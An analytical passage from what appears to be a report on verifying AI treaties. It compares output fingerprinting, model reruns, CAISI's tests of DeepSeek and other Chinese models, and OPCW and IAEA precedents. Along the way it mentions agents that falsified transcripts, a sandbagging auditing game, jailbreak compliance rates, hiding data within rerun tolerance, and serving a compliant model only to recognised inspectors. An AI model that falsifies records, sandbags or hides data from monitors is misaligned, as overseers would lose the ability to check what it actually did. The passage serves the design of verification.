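4. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where software checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

The operator can't change the data afterwards without changing the hash. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other built.

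Random checks work well for large breaches but badly for small ones. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time, however much traffic there was. If an attack accounted for only one record in a million, the same number of checks would have about a 0.3% chance of hitting it, so inspectors would need a lead. After Hugging Face's announcement, for instance, they could have demanded the outgoing traffic from 11 to 13 July and compared it with the agents' transcripts. That would have given METR the independent record it lacked, although a device at the boundary of OpenAI's network would have captured little of the message board, which was inside it.

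The scheme is still a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It doesn't try to solve the problem of physical monitoring, which is needed to rule out other routes, such as radio or power-line signals.

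Inspectors see only hashes, so the risk to the operator's secrets is low. The risk to users could be higher, because the operator has to keep the full contents for as long as the treaty requires, including conversations it might otherwise have deleted. On the paper's worst-case assumptions, a site with 200,000 chips would produce about 7 petabytes (7 million gigabytes) of answers a day. Storing them would be affordable, according to the paper, but the store would also be an attractive target for thieves and for the state's own police.

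### Rerunning sampled outputs

A fingerprint shows that the data hasn't changed since it crossed the boundary, but not which model produced it. To check the model, the secure facility can load the declared weights, enter the recorded request and see whether this produces the same answer. A different model would usually give a different answer. Because a model's output is partly random, the operator must also record the random numbers used to generate it.

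As with reruns of training, inspectors have to allow for small rounding differences, and an operator can hide data within that tolerance. The fingerprinting paper uses an estimate of about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits without any check. A site with 200,000 busy chips could write 400 million tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, its operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model, disguised as ordinary answers, in about 20 minutes. Even at 0.1 bits, this would take only a little over two days.

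Recent work may close most of that gap. Many systems can already reproduce an answer exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software designed to do this in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. An operator would have to log how it grouped requests and which software versions it ran. Inspectors would also need identical chips or an exact simulation of them.

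Rerunning the model would not expose every false record. In the falsified transcripts from July, an agent appeared to issue one command while a different one ran. A rerun could confirm that the model had written the command in the transcript, but not that the computer had run it. To verify a limit on tools, inspectors would need records from the machine that ran the command or from the network it used.

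Researchers have tested parts of this method on individual models, but it would also require building a facility that both states trust. It reduces privacy more than the other two methods because the weights and the users' messages must be together in one place. The facility could limit its reports to whether an answer matched. If it also checked for banned purposes, it would have to analyse what people had asked, and a state could misuse such a system to watch its own citizens.

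### Institute practices that carry over

Transcript analysis carries over well from capability testing to treaty inspection. AISI uses it in its tests, and METR's report links to an AISI account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. Inspectors would need the same skill at spotting odd behaviour and the same caution about AI tools that summarise it. They would also have to check that the record is complete, as METR did by methods such as tracing random messages back to their authors. Completeness is less of a problem in an ordinary capability test because the testers' own software creates the record.

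Treaty inspectors could also use repeat testing, with some changes. AISI's open software makes it fairly easy to run the same test after every update, which would show whether a new version had gained an ability or lost a safeguard. But an operator that recognised the inspectors could connect them to a compliant version and give everyone else a different one. Inspectors should therefore run some of their tests through ordinary accounts that the operator can't identify as theirs. They could check limits on who may use a system in the same way, by trying to sign up as someone the treaty excludes.

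The institutes would need partners for the rest. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce that includes its AI Safety Institute, national cyber security coordinator and signals intelligence agency, which is roughly the mix of skills an inspectorate would need. Baker and colleagues suggest that institutes could also fund research on verification and take part in pilot programmes. A first pilot could be small, since according to the fingerprinting paper, one server running a model, one gateway device and one server to check the outputs would be enough to represent the larger system.

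## American tests of DeepSeek and whether institutes get the same results

CAISI, the American institute, has tested Chinese models since 2025, and it needed nobody's permission to test most of them. These tests are the closest the institutes have come to examining a rival state's AI. They also raise a problem for any treaty with capability tests, because Chinese testers running the same model might get a different score.

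### What CAISI found

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The first results came out on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. The security gap was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

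The next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores don't fit that summary well. K2 Thinking scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on one of the two cyber benchmarks, and the models tied at 40% on the other. On one of the two mathematics tests, K2 Thinking scored 93.1% and beat GPT-5.

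In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
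| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

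To turn these scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model i gets a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

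Two more reports followed in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it came out in June, and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then overtook it in cyber tests that the British and American institutes ran together. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, the British practice network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April.

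### Benchmark choice and framing

Most of V4 Pro's deficit comes from the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points. It is level or slightly ahead on the science and mathematics tests. The size of the overall gap therefore depends on how much those three tests count. CAISI gives each of the five subjects equal weight, so the two tests in the table that are alone in their subjects count for more than the others. V4 Pro trails by 7.7 points in a simple average weighted this way, and by 4.8 if all nine tests count equally. CAISI's actual calculation is more complicated and also uses older benchmarks. V4 Pro's cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

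CAISI committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it chose tests to make DeepSeek look bad. It also held the agent software and token budgets constant across models. It has a reason to prefer private tests, because public questions may have been in a model's training data, and the model's score will then exaggerate its ability. V4 Pro did worse on both tests with restricted questions. But it did just as badly on the cyber test, which is public, so contamination can't fully explain the results. V4 Pro may be weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

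The framing is harder to defend. In the 2025 news release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the phrase. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It said CAISI's chart shows a widening gap and contrasted this with an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has held fairly steady. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, though it wasn't replying to CAISI.

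None of this shows that the scores are wrong. CAISI has published results that don't suit Lutnick's message, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But if the same kind of news release announced that China had exceeded a treaty limit, Beijing and many other governments would quote Lutnick and ignore the appendix. An inspectorate would have to keep its testers well away from anyone whose job includes promoting one side's industry, as CAISI's does.

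In its security comparisons for GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on, but tested the Chinese models without any added filters. Its reason was that this is what each user would get, since people who download a Chinese model run it without them. That is fair for a company choosing a product, but it doesn't show which model is more resistant to misuse when neither has added filters.

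### Weights that anyone can download

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own rented servers. It avoided Z.ai's online service, where the company could have logged the questions or switched models. CAISI then reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It had also run the DeepSeek models from local weights in 2025, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

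Outside tests of this kind provide much of the public evidence about Chinese models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have done more tests in private.

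The institutes tested Kimi K3 without its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The model's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. UK AISI planned to test the model on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out.

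A foreign institute can't test a model that a company hasn't released. The eight-month lag that CAISI found is between publicly released models, so it would be the same if a Chinese company had a much better model that it kept private. A treaty could make this worse, because a state that was about to break a capability limit would have a reason to stop publishing weights. Even an institute that has the full weights may miss something. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

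Chinese institutes also have less access to American models than CAISI has to Chinese ones. A Chinese institute could download gpt-oss and test it just as CAISI tested DeepSeek, but it couldn't do that with GPT-5.5 or Claude. In the public versions of those models, filters would block many of the cyber tasks, whereas CAISI got its 2026 capability scores for the top American models with those filters switched off. Chinese scientists could therefore check only half of CAISI's comparison and would have to take the rest on trust. They couldn't check even half of the Kimi K3 comparison, because the institutes didn't name the American models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

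### Whether two laboratories would agree

The British and American institutes give different estimates of how far China is behind, and much of the difference is probably due to what they measure. AISI, which measured cyber skills, estimated that the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI averaged five subjects and put V4 Pro eight months behind. On cyber alone, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, and that gap falls inside the British range.

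A smaller discrepancy is harder to explain. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, with a standard error of 0.9. In the joint report two weeks later it scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The scores differ by more than three standard errors, even though the model and benchmark were the same and one institute took part both times. The set-up or scoring presumably changed, but the joint report doesn't mention it. The three-point difference hardly matters in a comparison with models that scored 76%, but if a treaty set a threshold of 23%, GLM-5.2 would fall below it in one report and above it in the other.

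CAISI's notes reveal several other choices that change a score:

- **The wording of the prompt.** Without a custom answer format from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are less than two points apart on all three of those tests, so the format could decide the ranking.
- **Agent software and budget.** CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks differences in prompts, software and token budgets are the likely cause.
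- **Language.** K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.
- **The question set.** CAISI expanded its list of censorship questions between September and December 2025, and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable.

The Network has studied this kind of problem directly. CSIS noted that its founding statement suggested members might exchange or jointly develop evaluations, and they have since held three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without inventing things, and performance in several languages. In the second, in early 2025, members gave two models with public weights more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Both people and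 AI judges marked the answers, and how well they agreed varied, so the choice of marker could change a score.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cyber attacks. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The participants ran a mixture of open and closed models on public benchmarks and were more interested in how to run the tests than in which model did best. That was sensible for a first attempt at testing agents together, but it also means the exercises were friendly workshops that nobody could fail. No laboratory lost the right to test anything because its results were poor.

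### How chemical weapons laboratories prove their competence

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, does fail laboratories. If its inspectors need a sample analysed away from the site, the convention requires them to send it to at least two designated laboratories. A laboratory has to do well in a series of proficiency tests to be designated, and keep passing them to stay designated. The OPCW holds these tests twice a year. Each laboratory receives samples without being told what is in them and has 15 days to report. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there, because in a real case that mistake could lead to a false accusation.

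American, Chinese and Russian laboratories have all taken these tests and earned designation. They don't have to trust one another's governments, only the test.

The OPCW sends laboratories real samples along with controls, some blank and some containing a chemical it has added, and doesn't tell the analysts which is which. This caused a dispute in 2018, after the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample, which had nothing to do with Salisbury. It could answer within days because it had good records of what it had put in each sample.

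### What an AI version would need

**A fixed model.** Every laboratory would have to test the same weights, confirmed by a fingerprint, in the same number format and with the same serving software. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed 8-bit format because Z.ai seems to do so for its own users, but another laboratory might reasonably have chosen 16 bits. Sharing a model is in one way easier than sharing a chemical sample, because a model can be copied exactly and isn't used up by testing. But no state would send out copies of a secret model, so the second laboratory would have to run its tests where the weights are kept.

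Laboratories that agree on a token budget also need to agree on how to count tokens. CAISI uses "weighted tokens": an output token counts as 1, a new input token as 0.25, and an input token that the model rereads as 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which only 200,000 are new. AISI's method would count 10.1 million tokens, and CAISI's would count 346,000. Two laboratories that agreed to "a million tokens" but used different methods could run tests that differ in size by a factor of nearly 30.

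An organiser could send each laboratory a few blind controls, which are models whose abilities the organiser knows but the laboratory doesn't, as in the auditing game for sandbagging. Suppose a laboratory has to classify five controls correctly in each of three rounds. A laboratory that is right 80% of the time on each model would have only a 3.5% chance of classifying all 15 correctly, while one that is right 99% of the time would have an 86% chance. The blue team, which tried to detect the sandbagging in that game, got at most two out of five right, so it would have failed in the first round. Possibly no institute could pass such a test today, which would be worth knowing before a treaty depended on an institute's results.

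Each laboratory would keep its complete transcripts, its settings and a sealed copy of the tasks. A third laboratory could then mark the answers again or rerun any disputed attempts.

Agreement between laboratories isn't proof that they are right, though. AISI and CAISI both use Inspect, the British testing software, so a fault in it could mislead both in the same way. OPCW laboratories guard against this by identifying a chemical with at least two different techniques. An AI laboratory could likewise run the agreed protocol first and then spend a fixed number of hours trying to get more out of the model by any method it liked. If one laboratory succeeded in that second part and the other didn't, they shouldn't average the results. The success would count, provided that the other laboratory could repeat it from the transcript. (Whether a confirmed result amounts to a breach is a separate,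 political decision.)

American and Chinese laboratories could each test gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, whose weights are already public, and compare their results. This trial would be cheap and wouldn't require anyone to reveal a secret. The idea has some support in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the report's contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, though it doesn't represent any government's position.

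### Whether models change too fast

One could object that AI tests go out of date faster than chemical ones. Sarin is the same molecule it was when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, but a protocol written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. CAISI's own tests support this objection. The two cyber benchmarks in its December 2025 report had become "historical" by July 2026, and the leading models now score 95% or more on the mathematics tests.

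This is a strong objection to a fixed list of tasks, but proficiency tests don't need a fixed list. The OPCW changes the chemicals in each test and keeps the rules, and an AI body could do the same with its tasks and control models. The time available is also less of a problem than it sounds. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model's release, and the two institutes needed only seven days for a narrower look at Kimi K3.

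It is harder to keep a treaty limit in the same place while the tasks change. CAISI's statistical method helps, because new tasks can go on the old scale if some of the same models attempt both old and new tasks. A treaty could also define the limit by an archived model instead of a score. For example, it could ban states from building anything better at cyber attacks than a certain open model from 2026. Laboratories would run the old and new models on the same current tasks, with the same budget and the latest elicitation methods. That only works if "better" can be reduced to a single number. V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics but falls well short of it in cyber, which suggests that a treaty would need a separate limit for each dangerous ability.

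## North Korea in 1992: how a measurement became a charge

Laboratories can agree on a measurement while governments disagree about what it proves. This happened in the dispute between North Korea and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 North Korea declared how much plutonium it had separated, and the agency's samples didn't match the declaration. In April 1993 the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, found North Korea in breach of its obligations, though it still didn't know whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

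### The declaration and the samples

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the safeguards agreement that gave inspectors their rights only came into force on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its Initial Report, a list of its nuclear material and installations. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990, at an unfinished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It showed inspectors the plutonium and some of the waste. They sampled both, and by July the results no longer matched the declaration.

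The inspectors relied on isotopes, which are versions of an element with different atomic weights. Uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that plutonium turns into heavier isotopes such as plutonium-240 and plutonium-241, so inspectors can estimate from the mixture how long the fuel was in use. Chemical separation doesn't change the mixture, and it leaves traces of plutonium in the waste. The separated plutonium and the traces in the waste from the same round of separation should therefore have the same mixture of isotopes.

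Analysts can also estimate when a separation took place. Plutonium-241 decays into the element americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again as the plutonium-241 decays, about 5% of it in the first year and 9% in the first two. Samples with different ratios of americium to plutonium-241 probably come from separations at different times.

Hans Blix, the agency's director general, explained the results to the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The waste didn't match the declared plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste that inspectors hadn't seen. The analyses also suggested several campaigns instead of one. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs, which meant the matching gloves had to be somewhere.

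The samples couldn't show how much plutonium was missing, because isotopic ratios are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Blix acknowledged that mistakes in such declarations are common and that a closer look usually clears them up. The agency and North Korea resolved some minor inconsistencies, but the main ones remained unexplained after months of questions and meetings.

### The request to see two sites

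The inspectors looked for the missing waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating eight kilograms would leave about 1,600 cubic metres, more than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

American intelligence had found places at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that might hold such waste. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two suspected sites. The officials decided that one was unrelated to nuclear work and dropped it. The other appeared to be a one-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed that a suspected waste store nearby was being covered with earth, the road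 to it removed and trees planted.

The agency first asked to visit the building and the buried store informally, because it thought North Korea would accept that more easily. North Korea refused, and on 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allows one when the agency considers its information inadequate for its work. The agency had never used this power to enter an undeclared site.

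In replies that the IAEA attached to its report, North Korea objected that the sites were military and non-nuclear, and that the evidence against them was intelligence "fabricated by the United States", a hostile power. It said that if it opened one military site, the Americans would demand another. It also said the agency was ignoring North Korea's demand for an inspection of American nuclear bases in South Korea.

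North Korea had some reason to fear spying. The United States had an obvious interest in seeing its military sites, and one of the first two leads had come to nothing. But these objections didn't explain the evidence from samples that the agency's own inspectors had taken from material North Korea handed over. Blix replied that calling a site military couldn't exempt it from inspection, and he offered to discuss ways of protecting its secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples.

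### What the scientists found and what the Board decided

The agency's staff and its Board reached different kinds of conclusion.

| Conclusion | Who reached it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The declared plutonium and waste don't match | Agency staff | Analysis of samples |
| Two sites are probably linked to nuclear waste | Agency staff | Satellite pictures |
| Access to the sites is "essential and urgent" | Board, 25 February 1993 | The staff's findings and North Korea's replies |
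| North Korea is in non-compliance | Board, 1 April 1993 | Refusal of access |
| The agency can't verify that nobody diverted material to weapons | Board, 1 April 1993 | Refusal of access |

Blix said North Korea had broken articles on cooperation and access. Neither finding of 1 April accused it of diverting plutonium or building a bomb. By then nobody disputed that it had refused the inspection, so the harder political judgement was probably the one in February, when the Board met in closed session, saw the satellite pictures and decided without a vote that inspectors had to see the sites. That decision obliged North Korea to act without delay, even if the two sides were still in a formal dispute over the agreement.

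North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the treaty, and four days later it said it couldn't receive inspectors. After the April finding, the agency referred the matter to the Security Council, as its statute required.

After the finding, the inconsistencies were still unresolved in December 1993, and safeguards in the country had deteriorated further, according to a later IAEA report. By May 1994 North Korea was unloading fuel rods from its reactor. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the agency would lose its chance to select rods for later measurement "within days", and would then be unable to verify how much plutonium the country had produced.

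AI records are easier to destroy than the evidence in those fuel rods, because staff can delete training logs and old checkpoints in minutes. A treaty should therefore require a state to preserve its records from the moment inspectors raise a question, and preferably to deposit sealed copies before then. Otherwise, inspectors would have little left to examine after a dispute as long as North Korea's.

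### How the agency sets its standards

In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA says that it can't be absolutely certain of detecting all missing material, and it sets standards for quantity and time instead. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in production. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon if the necessary equipment were ready.

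| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The inspection goal for a plant has a quantity part and a timeliness part. Inspectors should be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity of material between two full inventories, and that nobody has taken that much in a single action during the year. How soon they need to notice a removal depends partly on the conversion time, which is how long a thief would need to make a weapon from the material. Used fuel takes longer to convert than separated plutonium, so inspectors can check it less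 often.

The agency also sets a target for detection probability, which depends on the country and the route it might use to obtain material. One example in the glossary is a check of fresh fuel with a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect, such as a dummy in place of fuel. Using such a check means accepting in advance that it will miss half of these cases, which may be reasonable if it is one of several checks.

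A false-alarm limit is necessary because measurements are never exact. The agency calculates "material unaccounted for" as

(starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock.

At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the result is rarely zero even when nobody has taken any. For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the agency expects a standard error of about 1% of the material in the balance.

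Suppose a plant handles 800 kg between inventories and the standard error is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and the agency accepts false alarms 5% of the time, it can raise an alarm only when more than about 13 kg appears to be missing. It would then detect a loss of 8 kg only 26% of the time. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise the threshold to about 25 kg and reduce the detection probability to 2%. To get 90% detection with 5% false alarms, the plant could handle no more than about 270 kg between inventories. Better accounting only partly solves this problem, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

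The Board acted because North Korea wouldn't explain the inconsistencies in its declaration. The decision didn't depend on any of these quantity standards, and the missing plutonium could have been far less than 8 kg.

A compute treaty could define its own significant quantity as the amount of undeclared computing needed to train a forbidden model. Under MIRI's draft treaty, that would be 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could do that much computing in about three days at 40% use, so inspectors would need to notice a diversion much faster than the one to three months available for used nuclear fuel. They would also have to keep lowering the figure as algorithms improved, whereas the nuclear agency can leave its 8 kg figure unchanged for decades.

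### Three inspections or seven

How much uncertainty to tolerate is a political choice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on it in the early 1960s, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. The governments argued over how many visits to allow.

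The United States kept lowering the number of yearly inspections it asked for. TIME reports that it suggested 20 in 1960, when the Soviet Union proposed three. Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven. In April, the American and British ambassadors were believed to have offered 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past.

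Khrushchev offered two or three inspections. He told Kennedy that he considered them unnecessary and was accepting a quota only to get an agreement. He often argued that more than three would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history. The Kennedy administration was also divided over how many inspections it needed. After two informal conversations held without an interpreter, the Soviet side believed that the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections, but he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

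Science could help calculate the chance that inspectors would visit the site of a secret test. Suppose a country had 50 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. But no seismologist could say whether 28% was enough to deter Khrushchev, or whether raising it to 55% was worth four more visits by foreigners to Soviet territory. Those answers depended on how much one secret test would matter, how severe the response would be, and what the US Senate would accept.

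Better instruments didn't settle the argument over inspections either. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued that advances in seismology made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted. That July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to a telegram from the American envoy quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The three governments then banned tests everywhere except underground, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

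An article in War on the Rocks applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. It argues that gaining more assurance can mean exposing more secrets, and that AI makes the problem worse because analysts could use it to combine harmless-looking compliance data with satellite images and hiring records to work out a laboratory's plans. The article recommends "filterability", the inspected state's ability to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Kennedy had offered a similar but simpler safeguard, saying he would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, provided that inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place.

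### What an alarm is worth

AI inspectors would also have to choose how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose their detector catches 87% of breaches and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, as in the simulated day-long test of data-centre power. Suppose also that a breach is under way on one in every 1,000 site-days, where a site-day is one site watched for one day.

In a million site-days:

1. There are 1,000 site-days with a breach, and the detector raises an alarm on 870 of them.
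2. There are 999,000 site-days without a breach, and it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, or 999.
3. The share of alarms that are right is 870 / (870 + 999), or about 47%.

Breaches are so rare that most alarms from a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would be false.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With another detector of the same quality, both would raise an alarm on about 757 of the 1,000 site-days with a breach (87% of 870), but on only about one of the 999,000 site-days without a breach. When both raised an alarm, they would be right 99.9% of the time.

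| How common breaches are | One alarm is right | Two independent alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 site-days | 90% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 88% |

Requiring both alarms gives inspectors more certainty but lowers the detection rate from 87% to about 76%. If they responded to either alarm instead, they would catch 98% of breaches, but only a third of their alarms would be correct.

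Two power meters of the same kind wouldn't be independent, because an innocent job that registered as training on one would probably register as training on the other. If the second meter repeated half of the first one's false alarms, an alarm from both would be correct only about 60% of the time. Combining a meter with something that fails for different reasons, such as chip records or a witness, would be better. The North Korean evidence was varied in this way, since an error in analysing plutonium samples wouldn't make a hidden storey appear in a satellite picture.

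However, statistically independent evidence can still be politically unacceptable. North Korea rejected the pictures because they came from an enemy, regardless of their accuracy. An AI inspectorate would be in a stronger position if, like the IAEA, it got its first evidence from its own instruments and used national intelligence only to decide where to look next.

How sure inspectors need to be depends on the action that would follow. A 47% chance of a breach is ample reason to ask questions or request a visit, but it is far too low to justify sanctions, let alone the military strikes that MIRI's draft allows as a last resort. A treaty should therefore set separate standards of proof for a query, an inspection, a formal finding and a penalty.

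The IAEA already has terms for some of these stages. It calls an inconsistency in the records a discrepancy, which may have an innocent cause. If inspectors can't resolve a question, or if a state denies them access they have a right to, the matter may become an anomaly. Non-compliance means a violation of the safeguards agreement. The Board of Governors decides whether one has occurred, so an inspector's unanswered question doesn't automatically become an accusation.

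A treaty would also have to limit the number of visits or pay for a lot of them. At the rates above, 100 monitored sites would produce about 68 alarms a year, of which 32 would be real. With a quota of seven inspections, as Washington wanted in 1963, inspectors could follow up about a tenth of them. (One breach in every 1,000 site-days is a pessimistic assumption, and a long breach would set off repeated alarms at the same site.)

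### A capability score as evidence

Institutes that test AI models can offer a score showing what a state's model can do. This score would be weaker evidence than the plutonium samples in several ways.

One weakness is that AI capability has no agreed unit, and nobody has defined an amount of cyber ability that corresponds to 8 kg of plutonium. Nuclear laboratories measure in kilograms, which mean the same thing in Vienna and Pyongyang, and they can trace their measurements through a documented chain of calibrations to reference materials with known properties. A score of 70% on a cyber benchmark has meaning only in relation to that benchmark's tasks. CAISI's statistical scale makes models easier to compare, but it also depends on which models and tasks are included.

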